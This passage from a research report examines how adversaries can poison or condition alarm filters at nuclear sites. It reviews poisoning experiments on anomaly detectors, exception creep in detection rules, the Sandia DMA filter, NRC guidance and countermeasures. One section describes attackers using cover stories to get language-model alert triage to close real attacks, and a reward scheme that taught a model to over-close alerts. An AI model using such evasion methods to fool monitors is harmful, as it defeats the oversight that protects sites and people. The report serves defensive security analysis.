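That outsider would first need to know that the site has a filter and that it learns from dismissals. The filter would also have to group the induced alarms with the later intrusion, although the person stays outside during the former and enters during the latter. A coarse filter makes this easier because it puts many different events into one pattern. The outsider would also have to estimate the cut-off, the existing totals and the time of the next update.

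Even a good estimate would be hard to confirm, because an outsider cannot see the operator's screen. If no guard appears, the filter may have hidden the alarm, or an operator may have dismissed it after checking a camera or may still be watching. If operators resolve nine alarms in ten by camera, without sending anyone, ten alarms in a row would bring no guard 35 per cent of the time, even if the filter hid none of them. Sending a guard to every alarm increases the chance of catching the adversary, but it also makes suppression easier to detect from outside, because the guards stop coming when the filter hides the alarms. An insider could remove this uncertainty by telling an accomplice when the alarms no longer appear.

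## Experiments and records on detectors that are gradually retrained

Researchers have tested slow poisoning on recorded data since at least 2008, mostly with software that monitors computer networks or industrial equipment. One detector was missing half of the attacks within a few weeks, while another hardly changed. The reasons for that difference matter more for perimeter alarms than any single result.

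### The boiling frog

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) used traffic records from Abilene, a research network with 12 main hubs. The detector relied on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns behind most of the variation in a set of measurements. It learned four such patterns from traffic averaged over five-minute intervals and raised an alarm when too much of the later traffic did not fit them.

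The attacker in the experiment controlled one hub and wanted to flood a route through the network without triggering an alarm. In the week before the flood, the attacker sent varying amounts of useless traffic along that route. Because PCA bases its patterns on variation, this traffic shifted the learned patterns towards the route, and the flood then looked more like an ordinary swing in volume.

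With clean training data, the detector missed 4 per cent of floods. It missed twice as many after the attacker had raised traffic on the route by an average of 4 per cent, and 24 per cent after a 10 per cent rise. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues also spread the poisoning over several weeks, a strategy they called the boiling frog, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up. Increases of 5 per cent a week over three weeks, which compound to at most 16 per cent, gave the attacker a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection. They went on to develop a defence in *Antidote* (2009).

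The detector learned directly from the traffic, so the attack could work without anyone making a mistake. The chance of detection fell from 96 per cent to 50 per cent, though even 50 per cent would deter many intruders who have only one attempt.

### Fifteen rounds of poisoning

Li and colleagues tested a longer campaign, which they call chronic poisoning, against software that sorts network activity into normal and abnormal. Their attacker starts with normal examples and shifts them outwards until they lie just inside the boundary of what the software accepts as normal. Retraining on these examples moves the boundary towards the real attacks, and the attacker repeats the process from the new boundary.

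They ran 15 rounds against six common classifiers on three sets of network data. The table gives the accuracy of the worst and best classifier at each stage:

| Data set | Before poisoning | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDDCUP99 | 93–98% | 61–93% | 43–88% | 37–81% |
| NSL-KDD | 85–96% | 77–88% | 67–81% | 39–73% |
| Kyoto 2006+ | 93–99% | 65–93% | 41–81% | 41–57% |

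The early rounds gave little sign of how far accuracy would fall. On two of the data sets, five of the six classifiers were still at least 85 per cent accurate after five rounds. By the end, none was more than 57 per cent accurate on the Kyoto data.

The experiment's conditions favoured the attacker, who could add up to 7 per cent more data in each round. If every round used the full allowance, the attacker's examples would eventually equal or outnumber the original normal ones. No new ordinary data arrived between rounds to dilute them, whereas on a working network it would. The attacker could also check how the software classified each example before using it. An adversary at a fence would want the filter to hide one kind of alarm and otherwise work normally, which is harder to notice than a general collapse in accuracy.

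### Why larger attacks failed at a water plant

Kravchik and Shabtai mostly failed to poison a detector even when they gave their attacker full knowledge of it. They used records from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses sensor readings and then tries to reconstruct them. It reconstructs unfamiliar readings less accurately, so a large error raises an alarm. In a typical attack, the attacker reports a falsely low water level so that the plant keeps filling a tank until it overflows. To prepare for this, the attacker feeds in smaller false readings for the detector to learn from.

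The researchers retrained the detector only on data that had raised no alarm, so each false reading had to be small enough to pass but large enough to shift the model. On a simple artificial wave that ran from −1 to 1, with an alarm threshold of 0.2, the attacker could gradually build up to a false change of 0.4, but needed more poisoned examples than there were genuine ones. When the detector examined short overlapping stretches of the signal, as such detectors usually do, the attacker could not hide any significant rise above the wave's normal peak.

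Kravchik and Shabtai then tried ten attacks from the plant's records and could not hide any of them at full size. After they reduced the attacks, four went undetected. One of these needed no poisoning, because its error was already below the alarm threshold. The other three worked at about a third to 70 per cent of their original size. Adding two related sensors to the model blocked all three, and halving the threshold made the fourth detectable.

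Where poisoning worked, it took only one or two false sequences. But the researchers kept the training data short, and their tests on artificial signals showed that the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly in line with the amount of training data. A detector trained on a longer history would probably have been harder to poison.

Three things seem to explain why this attacker did so much worse than the one on the Abilene network. Most of the plant attacks pushed a reading far outside its normal range, so the intermediate steps raised alarms too. The readings were also physically connected. The level in a tank depends on the flow into it, so a false level soon conflicts with the flow meter's reading, whereas network traffic can rise for many innocent reasons without breaking any physical law. Finally, PCA responds strongly to added variation, and Rubinstein and colleagues had designed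 their poison to exploit that.

A filter that learns from dismissed alarms loses the first of these protections, because an example gets into its training data by raising an alarm.

The 2020 experiment tested only one type of neural network. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues later argued that attackers may turn to poisoning because it is hard to cause serious physical damage while evading a neural network detector without poisoning it.

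### Attacks with harmless labels

A later experiment is closer to what happens when alarms are wrongly dismissed. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) added records of real attacks on the same water plant to the training data as if they were normal operation. They tested 11 detectors with 1 to 10 per cent extra data, choosing the attack records at random in some tests and choosing those most similar to normal operation in others. They also tried adding small random errors to normal records.

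Mislabelled attacks did the most harm, while random errors had relatively little effect. Detectors that assess a new record by its distance from earlier ones, or by how many similar records surround it, were the worst affected. If the training data contain an attack labelled as normal, the next attack of the same kind has a close neighbour labelled normal. A filter that hides alarms because they resemble ones dismissed in the past would work in much the same way.

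The test may exaggerate this weakness. For most of the detectors, the researchers split the records individually instead of keeping each attack together, so the training and test data could contain records from the same attack, only seconds apart. A real attacker's next attempt would usually differ more from the last, but an adversary who repeatedly sets off one sensor in the same way might produce alarms nearly as similar as those records.

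PCA was among the more stable methods in these tests, although the boiling frog attack had defeated a PCA detector. Ozbek and colleagues did not design their poisoned data for any particular detector, which may explain the difference. They also found that a detector's performance on clean data did not predict how well it would withstand contamination. A site therefore can't judge its risk from the type of filter or the filter's scores on clean data alone.

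Screening training data for suspicious examples may catch only crude poisoning. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) examines software agents that learn to predict the results of their own actions. On one task, a screening test caught 40 per cent of aggressively poisoned recordings and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of clean ones. The test became less effective as the attacker made the poisoned data look more ordinary.

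### Exceptions that pile up without an adversary

Suppression can also grow when no software is learning and nobody is attacking. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran compared 8,234 pairs of successive rule versions in SigmaHQ and found that maintainers added exclusions about five times as often as they withdrew them. They counted a change as a suppression if the rule's list of exclusions grew and the rule did not start watching for anything new. This gave 1,642 additions, but when one of the researchers checked a sample by hand, he confirmed 48 of the 58 suppressions he could judge, so the true number may be nearer 1,360. Similar mistakes affect the count of withdrawals, so the ratio is more reliable than either count.

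Maintainers changed the exclusions of 559 rules, and 481 of those rules ended up narrower than they began while only 37 ended up wider, so a few badly written rules do not explain the result. The collection grew over the nine years, but the average number of exclusions per rule also rose, from less than 0.1 to about 0.57.

Maintainers made about half of their withdrawals of exclusions within six months and three-quarters within a year, and almost none after two years. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion stops the alert that would have prompted the review. An adaptive filter has the same problem once it hides a pattern.

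One rule in the collection watches for programs that load a Windows component used to manage backup copies. Legitimate backup software does this, and so does ransomware just before it encrypts a victim's files. Maintainers gave the rule 27 exclusions, of which 24 are still in force. The other three disappeared only because somebody rewrote them slightly. In October 2022 the maintainers exempted everything in the main folders for installed programs and, in a note, asked users to replace this exemption with ones for the specific programs they needed. The broad exemption was still there three and a half years later.

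An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1 per cent of path-based exclusions, but most of these cover a single file name. About 12 per cent of all path-based exclusions are both broad and open to such an attacker. Even a broad exclusion may be sensible in an organisation that uses the software concerned.

The physical counterpart would be a standing instruction to ignore a zone in high wind, or a threshold raised for the nesting season and never lowered. An adversary can exploit the first by waiting for high wind. Exceptions may be easier to notice at a nuclear site, where the alarm display should show every masked zone, than in a public collection whose users rarely read each change. However, the display would not show a raised threshold as a masked zone.

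### When a language model closes the alerts

Security teams have begun to let language models close alerts that a person would otherwise read. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this in a simulated company network based on public descriptions of Google's systems. In a two-day run, the earlier stages of detection found 39 of 73 attacks. Canale then gave a language model every alert and the events behind it, and let the model close the alerts it judged harmless.

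The model cut false positives from 32.7 a day to about 3. But Google's Gemini 4 also left 12 of the 39 detected attacks (31 per cent) without an open alert, and a smaller Google model left 17 (44 per cent). A team that measured only the 90 per cent drop in false positives would have missed these losses.

Nobody had tried to deceive the models in that test. In another, Canale had a program play an attacker who could rewrite certain text, such as a file path or the stated reason for an action. After each attempt, the program was told only whether the model had closed the alert, and then it tried again. The smaller model had already closed 19 of 46 attack cases without any deception. Of the other 27, the attacker got 22 per cent closed at the first attempt and 56 per cent within eight. Gemini 4 resisted better. Of 24 cases, the attacker got 17 per cent closed at the first attempt, and the total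 was still 17 per cent after four.

Direct commands to ignore the alert rarely worked. The successful messages were cover stories, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair. An induced alarm relies on a similar weakness, because it offers the operator an innocent explanation that fits what they can see. But Canale's attacker saw each verdict and could adjust the next attempt, while an adversary outside a fence usually must guess what the operator or the filter decided.

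These models did not learn from their own verdicts. Canale separately trained a small model by rewarding good decisions, and the results suggest how a poorly chosen reward can teach a filter to close too much. For its verdict, the model earned 1 point for closing a false positive and lost 1 for closing an attack. It earned 0.5 for sending an attack to a person and nothing for sending a false positive. If *p* is the chance that an alert is an attack, the expected rewards are

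closing = (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

sending to a person = 0.5p

Closing an alert therefore has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is below 40 per cent. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36 per cent of alerts about types of attack it had not seen. Afterwards it closed 43 to 86 per cent, depending on the run. Canale considers the reward a plausible cause but could not test this directly. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times as large would lower the threshold to about 15 per cent, which would still be far too high for a nuclear site. Two runs with that penalty gave mixed results.

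Language models also seem to make the mistake that the police made at Russborough House, treating an alarm as false because a search found nothing. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, compared five ways of using a model to investigate alerts. The model could search the surrounding records before deciding whether to dismiss an alert or pass it on. Every approach missed at least 40 per cent of the 225 attack-related alerts. When the searches returned no records, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88 per cent of the attack alerts.

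Asking the model to review its own decisions lowered its accuracy. One form of review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones, and another corrected 25 and reversed 132. Both times, the model often reinterpreted the evidence it already had instead of finding more.

Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in this test, and neither rule produced any harmless alerts in the sample. One failed web request means little, but hundreds from the same source suggest that somebody is probing the server. The models therefore failed mainly on alerts that look trivial one at a time. A series of induced alarms would look the same way to an operator who closes them individually.

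REFINE, which Chen and colleagues built, is the closest of these to a filter that learns from dismissed alarms. Its developers assume honest labels and exclude attackers who exploit its blind spots, so their results are a best case. Even under these favourable conditions, two rival learning methods without REFINE's safety rule caught only 49 and 58 per cent of later threats for one type of alert, compared with 81 per cent for REFINE.

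REFINE's training also shows that a filter based on written instructions can change abruptly. In one run, a single revision raised overall accuracy from 56 to 86 per cent but caused the system to miss two of the eight known threats. The safety rule kept that version from becoming the final one, but only because analysts had labelled those threats correctly. The mathematical limits on small steps offer little reassurance for a filter that can change this much in one revision.

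### From computer networks to fences

A perimeter produces far fewer events than a network, so some of these attacks are impractical there. Li and colleagues' attacker could add at least 2,100 examples over 15 rounds on the smaller of the training sets they describe in detail. At one induced alarm a night, that would take almost six years. But the proportion of bad data affects many models more than the number of bad examples does. At the hypothetical site with ten harmless alarms a day, one induced alarm a night adds 10 per cent to the alarm data, the highest level that Ozbek and colleagues tested. If the filter also trains on the long quiet periods between alarms, however, one alarm a night is a negligible share of its training data.

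Physical sites also get fewer chances to correct a mistake. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 per cent were true attacks. That share is even smaller than 1 in 3,650, but it still means between 2 and 13 true attacks a day. If the centre's filter starts hiding attacks, somebody has a reasonable chance of finding one by other means within days. A site with one intrusion a year may not discover that its filter is hiding intrusions until one succeeds.

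The strongest protection at a fence is probably the risk of capture. Suppose that an adversary needs 36 dismissals, as with the simple counting filter, and has the same independent chance of being caught each time:

| Chance of capture per alarm | Chance of completing 36 alarms |
|---|---|
| 1% | 70% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 20% | about 1 in 3,000 |

A long campaign would therefore be very risky for the adversary if guards regularly go out to check. If operators resolve most alarms by camera and the adversary stays out of view, the risk may be closer to that in the first row.

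Cameras could help in the same way as the extra sensors at the water plant, but only if the filter learns from the video as well as the fence sensor, and the video isn't just shown to the operator. A person climbing a fence should appear on video as well as shake the fence, so an alarm with nobody in view would differ from a real entry. This protection would still depend on how well the camera works in darkness or fog and how much of the fence it can see.

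Less frequent retraining slows attacks that need many small steps. If a site updated its filter once a year, an attack that needed 15 rounds of retraining would take 15 years. Infrequent retraining offers less protection when the filter accepts dismissed alarms as training data, because a year's worth of wrong labels could take effect in a single update. It does not slow attacks that rely on written exceptions, which need no retraining.

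The slow attacks in the network experiments probably transfer poorly to a fence, because they need too many events and too much control over each one. The human and organisational failures should transfer better. Wherever people have too many harmless alarms to deal with, operators can mistake a search that finds nothing for proof of safety, and exceptions can stay in place after the reasons for them are gone.

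None of these experiments poisoned a physical-intrusion filter through operators' dismissals. They all come from computer security and industrial control, so such a test may exist in the physical security literature or in unpublished work. Ozbek and colleagues gave attacks harmless labels without misleading an operator into assigning them. Chen and colleagues used real dismissals, but no adversary was trying to cause them. A direct test would have people judge alarms without knowing which ones an adversary had induced, and would retrain the filter on their answers.

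## Machine-learning alarm filters at nuclear sites

Nuclear researchers have tested Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA) more publicly than any other filter. Sandia developed it with a small company, Management Sciences Inc., and has run trials at three US power plants, but DMA is not yet a commercial product. Its developers have published a good deal about the nuisance alarms it removes but much less about how it performs against an opponent.

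### Trials of Deliberate Motion Analytics

Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA) began as a filter for nuisance and false alarms, according to slides of the same name by one of its developers (Blemel, 2024). It compares what different sensors detect at the same place and time, joins matching detections into tracks, and raises an alarm only if a track shows purposeful movement towards the site. Russell (2025), in *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm*, gives the example of a radar that produced about 100 nuisance alarms and one real one during a short shower. An operator could hardly pick out the person among so many alarms, but rain does not form a steady path towards a building.

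Sandia tested DMA at the Donald C. Cook plant on Lake Michigan in February and March 2022 and at Waterford 3 in Louisiana that August. In January 2024, it published a report on a third trial, at Monticello in Minnesota. The Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program (2025), a research programme of the US Department of Energy (DOE), planned a pilot at the Crane plant in Pennsylvania for a version that guards water intakes. Russell reports that DMA improved detection and reduced nuisance alarms in every setting except the water intakes, where the results were not yet final.

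Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2024) give figures for two of the ground tests, and Russell (2026), in *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors*, gives figures for drone detection:

| Test | Nuisance alarms from the sensors | Nuisance alarms after DMA |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and video, 28 hours | More than 150,000 | 0 |
| Cook plant, 61 hours | Thousands | None from weather or waves, but too many from wildlife to meet the DOE's requirement |
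| Three drone-detection radars, each combined with a second sensor | 33, 60 and 509 a day | 2, 2 and 4 a day |

The first row makes the improvement look larger than a site would experience, because no site would send an operator more than 150,000 unfiltered alarms in 28 hours, or about three every two seconds. A comparison with a conventional perimeter system in the same place and weather would be fairer.

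A clean 28 hours also leaves room for a fairly high alarm rate. If harmless alarms arrive at random, the chance of seeing none is

chance of no alarms = e^(−alarms per day × days)

A system that averaged 2.6 nuisance alarms a day would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing none in 28 hours. A tester would need about three days without an alarm to show with 95 per cent confidence that the average is below one a day, and longer if bad weather causes alarms in clusters.

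The evidence on detection is stronger. In what appears to be the same 28-hour test, DMA detected all 140 simulated intruders, 35 for each of four ways of moving. But these figures leave out the operator's assessment, because they cover only what the DOE calls sensing and, as Horowitz points out, the NRC calls detection.

If DMA works as well in daily use as in the trials, it could make the tactic harder. At the hypothetical site with ten harmless alarms a day, one induced alarm a night is 1 alarm in 11. If a filter cut the harmless alarms to one a week but still let the induced ones through, seven of every eight alarms would be induced. Operators would also have more reason to believe each alarm, because the filter would already have ruled out most harmless causes.

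The drawback is that the site depends more on the filter. Russell explains that DMA lets a site make its sensors more sensitive, which helps them catch stealthy intruders but produces many more raw alarms. A site that suspected its filter was hiding intrusions could not simply switch it off, because operators would receive far more alarms than they could assess.

### Whether DMA learns during operation

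Dismissals could corrupt DMA only if it keeps learning in use. Russell does not say whether it does, either in the 2025 plan or in the April 2026 status report, and neither does Horowitz in his slides on its regulatory approval, but they give some clues.

Sandia calls DMA artificial intelligence, but the methods Russell names are Bayesian techniques, clustering and multi-hypothesis tracking. Bayesian techniques revise a probability as evidence arrives, clustering groups detections that lie close together, and multi-hypothesis tracking keeps several possible explanations of which detections come from the same moving object. A program can do this with rules that never change. It may revise the probability that an object is a person several times in a few seconds, then start afresh with the next object.

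DMA also passes its alarms to a site's existing alarm system through a simple switch that signals only whether there is an alarm. Russell describes no way for the operator's verdict to get back to the filter. If testers find a weakness, the developers are to change the software themselves and then repeat a set of baseline tests to check that the change has not made detection or nuisance alarms worse.

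DMA is therefore probably closer to a fixed filter than to one that learns from dismissals. But Russell attributes its performance partly to its ability to recognise background noise, and does not explain whether engineers define that background at installation or the software keeps revising it. If the software does revise it, the filter could drift without operator input, like the detector in Kloft and Laskov's model. The commercial version may also differ from the one in the trials, because the developers plan to rewrite the code and Russell expects commercialization to take until September 2028.

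### The vulnerability assessment

Sandia discussed its test results with the NRC in July 2024. The NRC asked for a vulnerability assessment to find out whether DMA had any unacceptable weaknesses that the earlier tests had not revealed. Russell's plan for the assessment, published in September 2025, calls for security specialists to try to pass undetected through an area that DMA monitors.

Sandia's own specialists and DMA's developers test the system first. A team from several agencies then has about a month to test it, originally planned for March or April 2026. Russell considers the NRC's specialists essential and lists teams from the DOE, the Department of Defense and other national laboratories as desirable, since tight travel budgets might keep some away. Before each round, the testers learn how the sensors and the algorithm work, so they know far more than most outsiders would. When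 a tester gets through, analysts try to find out whether a sensor or the algorithm failed.

Russell expects any weakness to show up in the detection results as simulated intruders that DMA missed. Counting misses is a sensible way to measure whether a person can get past the system, but it could count an induced alarm as a success. If somebody approaches, sets off an alarm and leaves, DMA has detected that person correctly. The plan also includes no operators who receive and dismiss such alarms over time.

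The plan also doesn't test slow conditioning, in which repeated alarms gradually change how a filter or its operators respond. The specialists choose their own attacks in brainstorming sessions, so one of them may have suggested it, but a month of testing would leave little time for a slow campaign alongside the other attacks.

Sandia has put off testing DMA's cybersecurity. In September 2025 most of the code was still a development version, and Russell planned to move it to a sturdier programming language and apply a federal risk-management process before anyone tested it. That order makes sense, because testers would otherwise spend their time on code the developers were about to replace. But it could leave a gap if a later version learns in use. Physical testers look for ways past the sensors and cyber testers usually look for ways into the software, while induced alarms would reach the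 model as ordinary sensor data and honest dismissals. Unless someone assigns that problem to one team, each may assume it belongs to the other.

In April 2026 Russell expected the assessment to finish that June. The public may never see the findings, because the plan calls for a report with restricted circulation and possibly a secret appendix. A list of which numbered tests DMA passed would not be classified, but adding a description of each test might make it so. The secrecy is reasonable, since a list of successful attacks would help intruders at any site that bought the system. It also means that the lack of a published test of slow conditioning is not evidence that Sandia overlooked the problem or that DMA can withstand it.

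The company that wrote the code has no security clearances, so it might not be allowed to know about a flaw it has to repair. Russell planned to raise this with classification officials before the tests began.

### What the NRC's guidance asks for

The NRC's goal is at most one false alarm and one nuisance alarm per zone per day. It also wants sites to show a 90 per cent probability of detection with 95 per cent confidence, which a site can do by detecting 30 out of 30 simulated intruders. A system that detected only 90 per cent of intruders would pass that test about 4 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 30), so a perfect score is good evidence that its true detection rate is above 90 per cent.

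The NRC's 2023 draft offers sites two ways to test their perimeter alarms. Under the first, a member of the security force sets off the alarm in every segment of the perimeter at least once a week, and the site runs the full set of 30 tests twice a year. Under the second, each weekly test is a realistic attempt to get through undetected, and a sensor that detects 50 of the year's 52 attempts needs no further annual test.

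Weekly tests could reveal that a filter had started to hide alarms, because a tester would cross the perimeter and no alarm would appear. They would miss a filter that hid only alarms unlike the tester's. They also show little about whether operators still trust the system. Under the first option, the tester tells the alarm stations beforehand, so an operator who no longer trusts alarms from a zone will still respond correctly to the test.

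The draft also asks sites to record their equipment settings and justify any change. This works well when an engineer raises a threshold, because the engineer can write down a reason that others can later question. A filter that retrained itself might change thousands of internal values at once, and the only recorded justification could be that operators had dismissed similar alarms, which an adversary may have triggered to bring about that change.

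A site with a new system needs a year of alarm data before it calculates its own normal rates of false and nuisance alarms. If a badly adjusted sensor or a patient adversary inflated the first year's figures, later alarms at the same rate would look normal. The draft allows for alterations to the system during that year, so staff may well find a bad sensor, but would have more trouble recognising an adversary.

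The draft allows for technologies that it does not specifically cover. Horowitz quotes its requirement that both the site and a qualified independent body, such as a national laboratory, test a new system's performance before the NRC considers it. Sandia helped develop DMA, so another laboratory might have to provide the independent test. The requirement also suits fixed filters better than adaptive ones, because if a filter retrains itself after passing, the site is no longer using the version that was tested.

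This draft is not in force. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list of guides, *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*, last updated on 8 September 2026, still gives the 1997 version as the latest. In its periodic review of that version, the NRC acknowledged that the guide does not account for new technologies that need different test methods. Horowitz nevertheless concludes that a plant could use DMA under the existing rules, with performance tests and several exemptions or approved alternatives.

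### Does a low alarm target reward suppression?

A site can meet the alarm-rate goal either by removing the causes of nuisance alarms, such as overgrown vegetation, or by hiding the alarms, so even a filter that hid every alarm would meet the goal.

The detection goal rules out a filter that crude, because it would fail its first test. Selective suppression is harder to catch. Suppose a filter hides every alarm from one kind of approach and lets all others through. If that kind makes up 1 in 20 of the approaches that testers try, and they choose at random, 30 tests have a 21 per cent chance of missing the problem. If it makes up 1 in 100, the chance is 74 per cent. Testers following the draft guide would concentrate on the approaches that are hardest to detect, which improves these odds. But what a filter learns to hide depends on which alarms operators have dismissed, so it could hide an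 approach that the sensors detect easily.

Sites face real but limited pressure to suppress alarms. Blemel's slides list regulatory problems ("fines, or worse"), complacent staff and higher costs among the possible consequences of excessive nuisance and false alarms. However, the NRC's figure is a design goal in a guide that sites do not have to follow, and the draft lets them adjust their commitments to local conditions. Sites also have other good reasons to want fewer alarms, as Y-12 found, so a reduction does not always mean that somebody is gaming the target.

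The definition of an alarm is the weaker point. The 1997 guide assumes that a sensor's alarm goes to an operator, but DMA stands between the two. In the 28-hour test, the sensors produced more than 150,000 nuisance alarms and the operator would have received none. That result misses the goal by a huge margin if alarms are counted at the sensors, but is perfect if they are counted at the console. Counting at the console makes sense for measuring an operator's workload, but if the filter suppressed more and more alarms, it would also make that look like steady improvement.

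The same choice affects a site's records. Nobody can record a cause for each of 150,000 alarms in little more than a day, so in practice the log would have to cover only the alarms that pass the filter. If the filter hid a series of induced alarms, a later investigator could find them only if the site had kept the raw sensor data.

### The proposed security rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is revising the rules that these guides are meant to support. Its proposed rule, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), published in June, would replace many detailed requirements for reactors with general performance standards. It would drop the requirement for isolation zones, the clear strips beside the perimeter barrier that make intruders easier to see, partly because better technology has reduced the need for them. Horowitz had listed this requirement as one from which a plant using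 DMA without such a zone would need an exemption, so the change would remove one obstacle to filters of this kind.

The proposal would keep the two staffed alarm stations and the two-operator rule for detection points. Operators in both stations would also have to know how every alarm was finally resolved. But as with the log, these duties would not clearly cover alarms that a filter hid before either operator received them.

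Other proposed changes could give sites fewer chances to notice a gradual decline. Plants must currently review their security programme at least every two years. The proposal would let them set the interval according to how important each part of the programme is to safety, and would cut tactical drills from four a year to two. The NRC argues that sites have mature training programmes and would still correct any loss of performance. That may be true of the skills that drills exercise, but a slow loss of trust in alarms from one stretch of fence would be easy to miss between reviews.

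With the NRC's approval, a plant could also rely entirely on police or other armed responders from outside. The police limits on false alarms at shops and galleries would be a poor guide to how officers would treat a reactor, especially since the plant would have to describe the officers' role in its security plans. But each unnecessary trip would cost more than sending an on-site guard, and outside officers would have less chance to learn which alarms are unusual there. The proposal requires such plants to have backup measures in case the outside responders are unavailable.

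The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers matters such as drug testing, would save between $561 million and about $1 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the rule's real purpose is to save reactor owners money and that it would let them dramatically weaken their defences. Public comment closed on 27 July. The rule was probably still a proposal in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different measure as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order.

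## Countermeasures and the evidence for them

An adversary who triggers nuisance alarms gains only if the site then responds less to alarms, because an operator stops checking them, someone switches off a sensor, or a filter hides them. A countermeasure can prevent this change or keep the site protected despite it. Researchers have tested only a few countermeasures against an opponent trying to defeat them, and those tests used email, network traffic and simulated computer systems rather than perimeter fences.

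| Basis for the measure | Measures |
|---|---|
| Tests against a simulated adversary | Rejecting training data that worsens performance, robust estimation, data sanitization, fixed limits on what a model may close |
| Mathematical proof | Limits on how far new data can shift a model |
| Tests without an adversary | Checking alarms by video, known threats that every update must still detect |
| Expert judgement, regulation and past failures | Two-operator rule, extra cover, escalation of clusters, labels with a confirmed cause, random review, expiry dates, logs and rollback |

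### Recorded video of each alarm

Whatever set off a sensor may have gone by the time the operator looks at the screen. Bowen and colleagues therefore recommend recording the moments just before and after each alarm in a clip of 3 to 10 seconds, ideally about 5. The clip repeats on one monitor while another shows the live picture. Experiments give this some support. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when people could check each alarm, but the images in those experiments were always accurate.

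If an adversary stays out of view, the camera records an empty zone, which the operator may take as proof of a fault. The recording is still useful, because a clear picture with no animal or moving branch shows that the alarm is unexplained, not that it is harmless. Several of the measures below depend on separating unexplained alarms from harmless ones. The main drawback of cameras is that they need maintenance. At Y-12, one camera was no help because it had been broken for six months.

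Bowen and colleagues also suggest logging when the operator acknowledges each alarm and when the assessment ends. Supervisors could use these times to notice that operators have become slow to answer alarms from one zone, or have begun to close them within a second or two, before anyone proposes switching that zone off.

### Switching off a sensor

Two operators must agree before anyone changes a detection point, but both will have seen the same run of alarms, so a site could also seek agreement from someone who has not. When severe weather forces a plant to suspend a security measure, for example, the eCFR already requires a licensed senior reactor operator to approve the suspension, with input from a security supervisor or manager. Requiring similar approval for a noisy sensor would cause some delay, during which the alarms would continue. Sites could also apply the two-operator rule to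 filters by treating each new class of alarms a filter hides as a change to a detection point.

If an officer watches a zone while its sensor is off, an adversary gains little by persuading the guards to switch it off. Federal rules require such extra cover to provide protection equivalent to what the site has lost and to be in place within set times. Under the text that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in June 2026, a site that misses those times would have to notify the agency within eight hours of discovering a weakness that could let someone in undetected.

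A senior official at Y-12 thought that overusing officers as substitutes for failed sensors had helped make guards complacent. An officer who stands by the same dead sensor for months will probably become less attentive. Each substitution therefore needs a deadline for repairing the sensor, and a site that keeps extending the deadline should count the zone as weakly protected. Nobody has measured how long an officer remains as effective as a working sensor.

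### Treating a cluster as a possible probe

US reactors must be able to defeat a threat that includes "deceptive actions, including diversionary actions", according to the eCFR, so a plant has good reason to plan for an adversary who tests its alarms. The simplest plan is to set a written threshold for the number of alarms in a zone within a given time. Once a zone reaches it, a supervisor treats the alarms as a possible probe, even if every search has found nothing.

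How often chance alone reaches the threshold depends heavily on which alarms the site counts. Suppose ten zones each produce an average of one harmless alarm a day, at random, and the threshold is three alarms from one zone in a day. Chance alone would reach it about 290 times a year. If operators can explain nine in ten alarms from the video and the site counts only the rest, chance would reach it about once in two years. Faulty sensors would add to this, perhaps by the 20 unexplained runs a year assumed earlier for the hypothetical site.

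The main objection is that an adversary could exhaust the response force by triggering the threshold again and again. That would be a serious problem if every cluster brought out the whole force, but a response can have several levels:

| What the site knows | Response |
|---|---|
| One alarm, with a cause visible on video | Record the cause |
| One alarm, with no visible cause | A second person reviews the recording |
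| Several unexplained alarms from one zone | One officer watches the zone while a technician tests the sensor |
| Any sign of a person, or an alarm from a sensor further in | Full armed response |

If each watch lasts eight hours, 20 faulty runs a year would take 160 hours of an officer's time. An adversary who caused a cluster every night would tie up one officer on each night shift. That is a heavy use of staff, but the rest of the force would stay free, and the adversary would have to keep returning to a watched location. Armed responders should not stand the watch, because federal regulations (eCFR) require at least ten of them at a reactor and bar them from other duties that could interfere with a response. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposes to let each plant determine its own number instead, so some plants may have fewer people to spare.

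The response levels protect the site only if guards do not lower them just because a search finds nothing. A supervisor should stand the watch down only after a technician has found the fault or someone has seen what caused the alarm. Otherwise, the adversary can return the response to the lowest level by staying hidden, as the thief did in Athens.

Other organizations may recognize a pattern that one site cannot. The NRC's proposed text gives a plant up to four hours to assess suspicious activity and report it, normally to local police first, then to the FBI and the NRC. But plants do not have to report activity that appears "innocent or innocuous", and an induced alarm works by appearing innocent. A written threshold for reporting clusters of alarms would make reporting depend less on how innocent they look. The case for these measures rests entirely on expert judgement, because no published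 trial has compared graded escalation with ordinary practice against an adversary who induces alarms.

### Frozen, adaptive or periodically retrained

An adversary cannot use dismissals to train a frozen filter, but freezing also preserves anything the filter has already wrongly learned to ignore. In one of Canale's simulations, software learned during a 12-hour warm-up which detection rules fired on harmless activity and suppressed them. False positives fell from 4,310 to 62 a day, while the share of attacks detected fell only from 69 to 60 per cent. But this kind of adjustment lost two-thirds of the detections on attack types that had played no part in the tuning.

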